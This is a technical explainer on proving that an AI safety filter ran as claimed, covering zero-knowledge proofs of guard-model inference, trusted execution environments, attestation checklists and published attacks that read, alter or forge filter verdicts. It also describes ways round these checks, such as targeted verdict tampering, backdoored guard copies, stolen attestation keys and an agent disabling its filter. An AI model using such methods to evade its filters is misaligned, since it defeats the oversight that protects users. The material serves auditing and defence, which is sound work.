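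The prover writes the computation as equations between whole numbers, with lookup tables for steps such as exponentials. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. In the sumcheck protocol, which many of these systems use, the verifier can check a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that

h(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab

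adds up to 11 over the four cases where a and b are 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the cases for b and leaves a open, which gives the line q(a) = 2 + 7a. The verifier confirms that q(0) + q(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say a = 5, and computes q(5) = 37. The prover must now show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 37. It sends the line h(5, b) = 11 + 15b, and the verifier confirms that 11 + 26 = 37.
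3. The verifier picks b = 4, gets 71 from the line and checks it against h itself: 1 + 10 + 60 = 71.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so with billions of possible values for a, the verifier would almost certainly pick one where the false line gives the wrong value, and the error would carry through to the last step. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. In a real proof, the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and the values for the final check come from the commitments to the weights and activations.

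If the evaluator computed the commitment from the weights that passed the tests, a valid proof establishes the "right filter" claim without trust in the operator or the hardware. If the proven statement includes the text's hash, the proof also shows that the filter ran on the right text. But the proof can be valid even if the model is backdoored, and no proof about the filter can show that the enforcement point applied the verdict.

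The verifier's own software must also be correct. Anthropic published a prover called FlashProve in November 2026 and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

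Most provers need exact whole-number arithmetic, while guard models normally run with rounded fractions. The proof therefore covers an integer version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that the integer version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Integer versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on knowledge and arithmetic tests.

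For a filter, it makes sense to test the integer version and deploy that same version. This also helps with ordinary audits: because the integer version's rounding is fixed, a trusted copy on any hardware should give exactly the same score.

### What proofs cost

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for any service. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cite about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 44 minutes for a one-token verdict. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an existing prover on GPT-2 and found that it took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the same machine needed to produce the response. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that run in parallel.

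The newest systems handle much larger models:

| System | Model | Proving speed on one graphics processor | Proof size | Time to check a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (44 a second) | 135 MiB | 19 seconds on one processor core | No |

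Help Net Security puts FlashProve's cost at 72 to 94 times that of ordinary service, per graphics processor. Solberg gives 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. These ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that VerInf, an earlier prover, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the model Maverick. At FlashProve's reported speed, the same proof would take about nine seconds.

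The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. It labels these results "alpha", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Infobae reports that the company has not released its code, so outsiders can't yet check the claim.

FlashProve's default proof suits a filter well. Solberg says the system reads up to 1,024 tokens and proves only the most likely next token, which could be a guard model's "safe" or "unsafe". But the policy text and the message would both have to fit in those 1,024 tokens. Infobae also reports that the system works only with mixture-of-experts models, and Llama Guard 3 isn't one. FlashProve is fastest when it proves 24 requests at once, but a full batch takes nearly four minutes. That is fast enough for an audit but too slow for an enforcement point that has to decide while a user waits.

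Sable's proofs can leak information about secret weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. The example service would reach that number in two days at an audit rate of 1%. An attacker with the weights could search for messages that even the intact filter would misclassify, so Sable is suitable only for filters whose weights are already public.

### Proving a sample of the computation

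A faster approach is to commit to every step and prove only some of them. Lim and Yong divide a model's computation into chunks and commit to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. They then prove the chunks at the input and output, plus a sample of the others. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all of them.

For a 70-billion-parameter model, they proved 5 of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds. Two of the five were the end chunks, which are always selected, so a single false chunk among the other 161 had a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of selection. The formula for recomputation audits applies here with 3/161 as the rate, and it takes 160 independent audits of the same fault to reach a 95% chance of detection. An attacker who alters one of those 161 chunks for one important message therefore has a 98% chance of escaping detection.

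Song's system checks the computation as the service actually ran it, rather than an integer version, within a tolerance for rounding. By default, its guarantee applies only if at least half of the computational work was wrong, or at least half of the generated tokens broke the sampling rule. Simply replacing "unsafe" with "safe" in a one-token verdict would change its only token, so the guarantee would cover it. But an attacker could alter the numbers in the last of 32 layers so that they produce "safe". This would change about 3% of the computation, too little for the guarantee to cover even if the threshold were lowered from half to a tenth. Lowering it that far would also raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by 6.6.

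*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The service commits to all the model's activations. The verifier picks a number in the output at random, checks that it follows from the weights and activations in the previous layer, then picks one of those activations and repeats the check layer by layer back to the input. The verifier follows a whole path because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the late layers, where checks at scattered random points would often miss them.

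Anchuri and colleagues' formal guarantee covers a service that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. It would suit an auditor who suspects that a supplier has replaced the guard model with a cheaper one. The guarantee is close to its weakest against a backdoored copy that gives the original verdict on 999,990 messages out of a million. They tested some deliberate forgeries, all of which failed, but they present this as experimental evidence, not proof. Their method also reveals some activations and weights.

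All three designs make sense against a supplier who skimps on computation for every request, since repeated audits will eventually expose this. Against rare, targeted tampering, an auditor should prefer a complete proof of a few messages to a partial proof of many, because a complete proof is certain to detect an altered verdict on any message the auditor has chosen.

### Whether filters are easier to prove than chatbots

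A guard model is smaller than the model it protects and writes only a word or two, but these facts help less with proving its computation than one might expect. People sometimes cite them as reasons to start with filters when using proofs.

Smaller models take less time to prove, but proving time doesn't fall in proportion to model size. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), lists *zkLLMPoT*'s (2026) proving times for the main operations of one pass over 512 tokens. A 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and models about a tenth of that size took 41 to 59 seconds. The choice of proof system can matter more than size. Sanjaya and colleagues' baseline took longer for 64 tokens of GPT-2 than Sable takes for 4,096 tokens of a model more than a hundred times larger, though Sable runs on a graphics processor and doesn't hide the weights.

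A filter's short verdict was an advantage when provers needed a separate proof for each new token, because a 200-token reply took 200 proofs and a verdict took one. Newer systems prove a whole sequence together, so the work of proving depends mainly on how many tokens the model processes, whether it reads or writes them. If a user's question has 200 tokens and the answer has 300, the chatbot processes 500 tokens. An output filter that reads both, along with 400 tokens of policy text, processes 900. If the filter checks the answer 30 times as it streams, the service needs 30 proofs, unless the prover can combine them.

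Very short messages are also inefficient to prove, because part of the work is the same for every proof. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), increasing GPT-2's input from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8. With much longer inputs, quadrupling Sable's from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens multiplied its proving time by 4.3. A filter that handles many short messages can spread the fixed work across them by proving several together. Lim and Yong packed 12 requests into one proof, and proving them separately took 6.5 times as long.

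Although activation probes take the least computing power of any filter to run, they may be among the most computationally demanding to prove. A prover could handle the probe's own weighted sum almost instantly, but a useful proof also has to cover the main model's computation up to the layer that the probe reads.

### Verifiable reward models

The closest thing anyone has built to a proved filter is a reward model with proofs of its computation. A reward model scores the quality of an answer to a question, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. Its structure is almost the same as a guard model's, and comparing its score with a threshold would produce a verdict.

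In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built proofs for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Generating a complete proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking one took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. When comparing two answers, the integer versions of the models agreed with the originals 93.5% to 99% of the time. An operator who converted a guard model to integer form would have to measure its error rates again, especially for messages that score close to the threshold.

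The most useful lesson for filters is that a proof should cover the record that accompanies a result as well as the computation. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of inference and tried six kinds of substitution in that record, such as presenting the result as the answer to another request. The proof remained valid each time because it did not cover the substituted fields. Their own system ties each score to the request, the committed weights, the numerical settings and the verifier version, and it rejected all six substitutions. The hash, nonce and policy version protect a signed verdict in the same way.

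One gap remains at the input, because the proof starts after the software has cut the text into tokens and turned them into numbers. For a filter, this leaves part of the "right content" claim unproved, since an insider could presumably pair the hash of a harmful message with the numbers for a harmless one. Closing the gap requires a further proof that links the text to its numbers.

If each proof occupies one graphics processor, auditing 1% of the example service's daily messages, or 10,000 messages, would keep 6 to 24 processors busy all day. One machine can re-run the filter on those messages in 67 minutes. An auditor who already has the weights gains almost nothing from a proof, since checking it takes longer than the 0.4 seconds needed to run the guard model again. Proofs are for auditors whom the supplier won't trust with the weights, or who have to convince a third party. If proofs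 require too much computation, the supplier could run the filter in a trusted execution environment, which adds much less overhead but, as Xia and colleagues point out, requires trust in the hardware vendor.

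## Running the filter in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a filter run at nearly normal speed on a machine whose operator the auditor doesn't trust. The processor keeps the operator out of the filter's memory and signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. Anyone who relies on that statement has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and sometimes the cloud provider.

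### How the hardware isolates a program

On an ordinary cloud machine, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware into virtual machines. Because it manages their memory, it can read or change anything stored there. An administrator who controls the hypervisor could copy a guard model's weights, or change a score from 0.995 to 0.03 after the model has computed it.

The processor in a TEE blocks outside software from reading the protected region. Most designs also encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips, using a key that no software can read. As Gloria Z explains, the hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but it can read only encrypted data. However, it can track which parts of memory the program uses and when, which sometimes reveals secrets. Newer TEEs also detect changes to the encrypted memory, including attempts to put back an old copy.

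This protection covers data only while it is inside the TEE. If the filter program sends every message to an unprotected log server, the operator can read the messages there without breaking any encryption.

### Measurement and attestation

Isolation doesn't help if the operator loads an altered filter to begin with. The hardware therefore hashes what it loads, and this hash is the measurement. A large system starts in stages, such as firmware, operating system and filter program. Before each stage runs, the hash of that stage goes into a special register r:

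r_new = H(r_old ∥ H(stage)).

Software can extend the register in this way, but it can't set it to a chosen value. Suppose the register starts at 0000 and the three stages change it to a41f, 2c88 and then 7d05. If an attacker alters the operating system, the second value will be different, and no later stage can bring the register back to 7d05 unless the attacker breaks the hash function.

To report this measurement to a remote verifier, the hardware needs a way to prove its identity. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and that key certifies a second key, which signs attestations. A chain of certificates links the signature to a root certificate that the manufacturer publishes, so the verifier can check that the signing key belongs to one of the manufacturer's chips.

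The verifier, the person checking the attestation, sends a fresh nonce, which the hardware includes in the signed statement. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks: the signature leads back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches an approved value, and the nonce is the one just sent. If all three succeed, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software. But the measurement describes the software at launch, so it stays the same if an attacker later takes over the running program through a bug in one of its libraries.

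### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Intel's SGX, the oldest widely used TEE for servers, protects a single application, called an enclave. The operating system stays outside the enclave, which keeps the trusted computing base small. But early versions had little protected memory and needed specially written software, so they were poorly suited to a 16 GB guard model.

Confidential virtual machines, such as those built on AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, protect everything inside them, including the operating system. Most existing software runs in them without changes, but everything inside becomes part of the trusted computing base. AWS's Nitro Enclaves also run a small virtual machine, but AWS's hypervisor isolates it and AWS signs the attestation, so users have to trust the company that rents them the machine.

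Large guard models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its H100 GPU and later models. The GPU has its own key and attestation, and in this mode it exchanges only encrypted data with the confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the GPU releases the keys for this connection only after the attestation checks succeed. A verifier needs both the processor's attestation, which identifies the filter program, and the GPU's, which shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode did the calculations.

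### One message from launch to the user's check

Suppose the example service runs its filter on a rented machine with a confidential GPU, and a user again asks which vaccines to get before a trip to Kenya.

1. **Launch.** The operator starts the filter program in a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware records the measurement 7d05. The program includes the policy text, the prompt template, the threshold and the expected hash of the weights. The weights are on disk in encrypted form.
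2. **Attestation.** The program creates one key pair for encryption and one for signing. It requests an attestation that contains the hashes of both public keys and a nonce from the supplier's key broker, a server that holds the key to the weights.
3. **Key release.** The broker checks the attestations of the processor and the GPU. If they are valid, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this program can read it.
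4. **Loading.** The program decrypts the weights, confirms their hash and loads them onto the GPU.
5. **Filtering.** The user's app sends its own nonce and checks the attestation. It then encrypts the question with the program's public key and sends it. The guard model gives it a score of 0.02, which is well below the threshold.
6. **Signed result.** The program signs a record with the verdict "safe" and the other fields described earlier, including the question's hash.
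7. **The user's check.** The app verifies the signature with the public key from the attestation and compares the hash with that of its own copy of the question.

The attestation has to include the filter's public keys. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could keep a clean filter running in a TEE, forward its attestation to users, and judge their messages with an altered filter on another machine. If the attestation includes the keys, the altered filter can't decrypt the messages or sign a record that the app will accept, because it doesn't have the matching private keys.

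A signed verdict doesn't show that the service obeyed it. If the enforcement point runs in the same TEE and signs every answer it releases, the app can reject unsigned answers. This protects users who want the filter, but it doesn't stop a user and an operator who both want to avoid it. A regulator concerned about this would need to compare the number of model calls with the number of verdicts.

### Releasing the weights only to an approved filter

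Key release makes some tampering fail before the filter judges any messages. If someone changes the filter program, its measurement changes, the broker withholds the key, and the altered program can't decrypt the weights. Key release also lets a supplier send a secret guard model to a customer's machines. But the operator can still run another model that needs no key, so users have to check the attestation themselves.

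The company OPAQUE has published a standard for this exchange, the Weight Custody Manifest, in which a developer specifies where a model's weights may be decrypted. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the broker issues a single-use challenge, then checks certificates, signatures and freshness, and whether the credentials have been revoked. The developer can withdraw access later, though a filter that is already running presumably keeps its weights until it restarts.

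The standard is still a preview for developers. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with made-up attestations. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic checks, so a buyer would have to retest the exchange on the actual hardware.

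### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built the most direct example of an attested filter, which they call proof-of-guardrail. In their setting, a developer offers an AI agent to the public and claims to run a well-known open-source filter on it. Users can't inspect the agent because its instructions are a trade secret, so the system has to prove that the filter ran while keeping the agent private. The system doesn't hide conversations from the developer, who normally handles them.

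The developer puts the filter in a public wrapper program f, which the TEE measures at launch. The wrapper then loads the private agent s, passes it the user's message x, applies the filter and returns the answer r = f(x, s). The attestation contains the wrapper's measurement and the hash H(x, r). Anyone can compute the expected measurement from the public code and check the attestation offline.

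Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and talks to people on chat platforms. The agent used GPT-5.1 and ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave. They put a small server in the enclave and made it the agent's only way to reach a language model, so the server could filter every input, tool call and output. They turned off streaming to make filtering easier.

Besides the trials with altered code and answers, another 100 trials each changed a random byte of the attestation, and the signature check failed every time.

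The enclave made each task 25% to 38% slower, mainly because of encryption and the extra programs that relay network traffic:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 verdict | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's answer to a ToxicChat prompt | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki, a tool that searches the web | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's answer to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

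The paper gives an average of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but the average of all four rows is 30%. These percentages are rough because the times varied a lot. For Llama Guard in the enclave, the standard deviation was 223 ms, while the difference between the two machines was 126 ms.

Creating an attestation took another 98 ms, and checking one took 5 ms. A person chatting with a bot would hardly notice the delay, but a single enclave making attestations one after another would need about 27 hours to cover the example service's 1,000,000 daily messages, so it couldn't keep up.

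The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run the agent. That is about $138 a month instead of $7.50. Most of the difference comes from the machine's size, because a Nitro Enclave has to hold the operating system and all the filter's software in memory. A service that already needs large machines would see a much smaller increase.

### What the attestation left out

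The wrapper ran in the enclave, but the guard model, Llama Guard 3, ran outside it. The wrapper sent each text to the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models. The attestation therefore covers the wrapper's code and its calls to the service, but not the classifier's computation. The wrapper can check that it has reached OpenRouter, but the company hosting the model could run a compressed or backdoored copy of Llama Guard without changing the attestation.

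This is a realistic concern, as the substituted model versions in Yang's study show. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the outside services, which are all listed in the public code. To prove how the whole verdict was produced, the developer would also have to run the guard model inside the TEE, probably on a confidential GPU.

Jin and colleagues also built a Telegram bot that produced attestations on request. Its signed data included the answer but not the user's question. A dishonest developer could therefore present a genuine, attested "No" as the reply to a question the agent never received.

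The paper's warning against advertising the system as proof of safety applies even if the guard model runs in the TEE. A financial news agent, for example, could still attach a valid proof to misleading advice. The paper suggests that users accept proofs only for filters that the research community considers good, because most people won't evaluate a filter themselves.

### Attesting an agent's decisions

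An agent may take dozens of actions before it answers, and a filter can judge each one. Duddu and colleagues record every action and verdict in the chained log of KNOX, the test environment for regulators described earlier. Before the agent starts, a planning model lists the tool calls that the user's request should need. A monitor compares each action with this list and with rules on privacy and operating system use, and blocks any action that doesn't fit.

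The hardware attestation for the whole log took 3 to 5 ms on an Intel processor and an H100, while each signature made with the key kept inside the TEE took about 0.1 ms. At that speed, signing the example service's 1,000,000 verdicts would take less than two minutes. The full system added less than 1% to the time the agents needed, not counting the time added by running them in a TEE.

The results also show that an authentic verdict can be wrong. The comparison with the plan was exact and made no errors in the tests. For privacy law, KNOX uses a language model as a judge. The judge caught every forbidden disclosure by agents built on two of the models tested, but only 81.8% of those by agents built on Google's Gemma-3-12B. The verdicts that let the rest through were also validly signed.

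### Tying a running filter to its test results

Knowing which guard model ran is useful only if someone has tested that model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs this test in a TEE. The supplier sends the model and the auditor sends the test program and test set, all encrypted, so neither has to show its secrets to the other. The TEE then publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model, program and test set to the score. Later, when the model answers a user, another attestation links the question and answer to that model and its score.

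An attested test of a safety filter would let auditors keep their test messages secret even when the supplier won't hand over the weights. Every verdict could then come with evidence that it was produced by the model that missed, say, 5% of a particular auditor's harmful messages.

The design also lets a supplier test a compressed copy of a model and deploy the original, with an attestation that the copy was made from the original. An auditor of a filter should instead require that the tested version be the one deployed, because compression can change verdicts.

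The prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to 4 bits, generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU. Very little of the slowdown came from the isolation itself, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this figure matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens were $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, a factor of about 48.

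| System | What the evidence links | Hardware | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-guardrail | Wrapper program, question and answer | AWS Nitro Enclave | What the guard model computed |
| KNOX | Request, plan, models, actions and verdicts | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Whether the judge was right |
| Attestable Audits | Model, test, score, question and answer | AWS Nitro Enclave | How the model behaves outside the test |

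### What companies already offer

Companies have mostly built TEE services to protect privacy. Gloria Z lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as running such services. The user's app checks the attestation and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the company can't read the conversation. The companies also publish logs of their software or let outsiders inspect the code. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to Apple's Private Cloud Compute in this respect.

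According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure offers a language model in a confidential virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference that uses trusted virtual machines and aims to keep prompts and outputs private.

A privacy service needs almost everything an attested filter needs, because users can't be sure their data stays private unless they know which program handles it. Gloria Z argues that the same program could send every request through a safety filter, so that a service could prevent misuse without letting staff read conversations. But a service's attestation covers its filter only if the filter is part of the measured software. If the service instead filters messages on an ordinary server before they reach the TEE, the filter isn't attested and the messages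 aren't private.

### What a confidential GPU costs

No published benchmark seems to cover a guard model on a confidential GPU, so the slowdown has to be estimated from chatbot benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran Mistral-7B, which is close to Llama Guard 3 in size. With 100 requests in progress at a time, the GPU completed 1.54 requests a second in normal mode and 1.32 in confidential mode, a drop of about 14%. Typical response times rose by 12% to 16% across the loads they tested. In another test, with 10 requests sent each second, confidential mode added a delay of about 21%, but the server was probably overloaded, since it could complete only about 1.5 requests a second.

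Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, tested the newer B200 GPU. It calculates about as fast inside a trusted execution environment as outside one, but each command sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer because the processor has to encrypt it. In one of their tests, a model needed 181 commands to write a token, which adds about 2.2 ms. A chatbot has this delay on every token, but a guard model that writes a single word would have it about once, which is half a percent of a 0.4-second check.

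The time a chatbot takes to produce its first token is probably the best guide to how much a trusted execution environment would slow a filter, because a guard model does little beyond producing that token. On a B200, this time rose by 2% to 10% for a model whose software was set up to avoid most of the overhead. For Qwen3-8B on standard software, it rose by 58%, because the processor and the GPU kept waiting for each other. With that increase, a 0.4-second check would take about 0.63 seconds. Patches from NVIDIA recovered nearly all of the lost throughput in a test with a larger model, so an operator should measure the overhead again after installing them.

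Loading the weights onto the GPU also takes longer, but only when the filter starts. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, loading a 16 GB guard model would take about 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3.

Small filters may not need a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that TEEs on CPUs reduced the throughput of Llama 2 models by less than 10% and increased response times by up to 20%. In some cases, they were cheaper than a confidential H100. An activation probe is small, but the main model it reads has to run in the TEE too. For a 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1.5% to 3% with well-configured software.

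All these overheads are small next to those of the cryptographic provers in the previous section.

### What the measurement has to cover

A measurement covers only what the hardware or the measured software hashes. Suppose the filter program reads its threshold from an environment variable, a setting that the operator passes to a program when it starts. The operator can raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 without changing the program. The measurement is still 7d05 and every signature is valid, but the filter now passes most disguised harmful messages.

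Other inputs can do more damage. An environment variable can make a program load an extra library, which can then change anything the program does. Operating system start-up flags can turn off protections. A filter may also download its policy text, a plug-in or new weights after the hardware has taken the measurement.

The safest solution is to put every setting in the measured image and have the program ignore settings from outside, but some data has to be loaded later. Schnabl and colleagues couldn't include model weights in the enclave's image because large files multiplied the enclave's memory use. Instead, their measured program hashes the weights when they arrive and includes the hash in the attestation. A filter can do the same with its policy text and threshold, as long as it hashes them before using them.

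The agent in Jin and colleagues' system also arrives after the measurement, and nobody outside can inspect it. If it could run commands inside the enclave, it might switch off the filter without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions, with no code of their own.

KNOX signs a list of the files and operating-system functions that the agent's tools may use, but it doesn't prove that the operating system enforced those restrictions. Enforcement matters because the monitor alone stopped only 74% of forbidden operations in one test, and the restrictions stopped the rest. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the installed restrictions to a measurement register.

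Text can also change between the user and the filter. Bicakci's design for judging grant applications removes hidden text from each document before a model reads it, so it records one hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, where an operator could remove more than the rules allow. An auditor who has the original can repeat the cleaning, hash the result and compare it with the second hash. A filter that converts attachments to text also needs to record a hash of the original and a hash of the text.

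### How to read an attestation

Someone who receives an attestation for a safety filter should check the following:

1. **Signature.** The certificates lead to the manufacturer's or cloud provider's published root, and nobody has revoked them. Even a valid signature can be false if an attacker has extracted the key by physically tampering with the hardware.
2. **Freshness.** The attestation contains a nonce that the verifier has just generated.
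3. **Hardware state.** Debug mode is off, and the firmware is a current version. In debug mode, the operator may be able to look inside the TEE.
4. **Measurement.** It matches a value that the verifier or an independent party computed from public code. A value supplied by the operator proves nothing.
5. **Settings and weights.** The evidence covers everything in the evaluator's manifest, including the template, policy text and thresholds, as well as environment variables and anything loaded after launch.
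6. **Keys.** The attestation contains the public key that signs the verdicts and the one that encrypts messages to the filter.
7. **GPU.** If the guard model runs on a GPU, there is a second attestation for it, tied to the same session.
8. **Outside services.** The measured program judges the text itself. If it calls another service, the verifier has to trust that service or get a separate attestation from it.
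9. **Content.** The signed data includes hashes of the question and the answer, and of the original file if the filter read a converted version.
10. **Enforcement.** The measured code releases content only after a "safe" verdict, and the user's app rejects answers that arrive without a valid signature.
11. **Test results.** Someone the verifier trusts has tested a filter with exactly these hashes and published its error rates.

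## How attestation can fail

Researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware that produces attestations, and an attacker can sometimes bypass it without breaking it. The damage to a filter depends on what fails. If secrecy fails, an outsider can read the filter's data, but its verdicts remain correct. If integrity fails, an attacker can change verdicts while the filter runs. If a signing key leaks, the attacker can produce valid attestations for a filter that never ran.

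### Reading the filter's data

A program's side channels are indirect traces of its work, such as timing and patterns of memory use. TDXRay, an attack on Intel's TDX, uses side channels to recover users' prompts from a confidential virtual machine. *OTRO* (2026) reports that the recovered text was over 90% similar to the original across several families of language models, although the memory stayed encrypted.

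Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the defence to software inside the TEE, which should not use memory in ways that depend on secrets. *OTRO* explores how to do this for the tokenizer, the component that leaked the prompts. Protecting the tokenizer would close one channel, but other parts of a filter could still leak secrets.

A filter with this weakness no longer keeps conversations private, though its verdicts don't change. A supplier could also use the leak to get the auditor's secret test messages, which go through the tokenizer like any other text.

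### Changing a verdict inside the TEE

If an attacker can write to protected memory and lower a guard model's score, the measurement will be unchanged (7d05), and the filter will sign the false verdict with its own key.

Battering RAM gives an attacker this access with a device that costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build it. Newer TEEs detect changes that software makes to encrypted memory, but Intel says the encryption on its server processors doesn't protect integrity against someone with physical access. An optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors can help against Battering RAM.

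Other attacks need only control of the host's software. StackWarp lets a malicious hypervisor corrupt the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its temporary data and its place in the code. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw low or medium, depending on the version of the scoring system, partly because the expected effect on integrity is limited. That rating may underestimate the danger to a filter, because a verdict depends on one comparison between a score and a threshold, and a small change in the right place could reverse it.

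AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) covers another integrity flaw, called Fabricked. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, covers a third, RMPocalypse. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 AMD disclosed another way for a hypervisor to undermine SEV-SNP's integrity protection.

Intel's TDX has had similar problems. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's review of TDX, done with Intel's help. The reviewers found one flaw that let a hypervisor take full control of a confidential virtual machine, and four that leaked memory from the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates these machines. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

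### Forging attestations with a stolen key

Suppose the operator of the example service extracts the attestation key from one processor. The operator can then run an altered filter on an ordinary computer. When a user's app sends a nonce, the operator writes a statement containing that nonce, the measurement 7d05 and public keys of their own choosing, and signs it with the stolen key. The statement passes the app's checks, so the app encrypts the user's question with one of those public keys. The operator holds the matching private keys and can therefore read the question and sign any verdict.

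A stolen attestation key is the worst failure for a remote verifier, who has no evidence except the signature. Help Net Security notes that a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the key was authorised or extracted. An attacker who reads or alters memory has to do it on the machine running the real filter, whereas a stolen key can sign any measurement on any computer until somebody revokes it. The attacker may also be able to use the key to get a secret guard model's weights from a supplier's key broker. Known-answer tests can still expose broad tampering, because they check the filter's verdicts.

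Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University have shown twice that extracting attestation keys is practical. WireTap extracted them from Intel's SGX using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) then extracted them from SGX and TDX on newer processors with all of Intel's updates installed. They could sign false attestations for either system on a machine with no TEE protection.

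They also ran a language-model application outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check. They presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own, which didn't require extracting a key from the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode inherits the weaknesses of the processor's TEE because a confidential virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the data before the GPU does (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both, but that wouldn't stop someone who can forge the processor's attestation.

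Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. If the program were a safety filter, the stolen key could be the one that signs its verdicts, and an attacker could then forge verdicts without running the filter. They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key, so compromising a single machine exposed the whole network. A service should therefore give each filter machine its own signing key.

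### AMD's version keys

AMD designed its attestation keys to survive flaws in old firmware. Each chip holds a secret seed s. In simplified form, the key for firmware version v comes from hashing the seed 255 − v times:

kᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s).

Someone who steals the value for version 20 can hash it to get the value for version 19, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 21. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore can't claim to be running the newest version.

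In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed from AMD's EPYC 7003 processors using only software. With the seed, they can forge attestations for any firmware version. They call the decisive step BadFuse.

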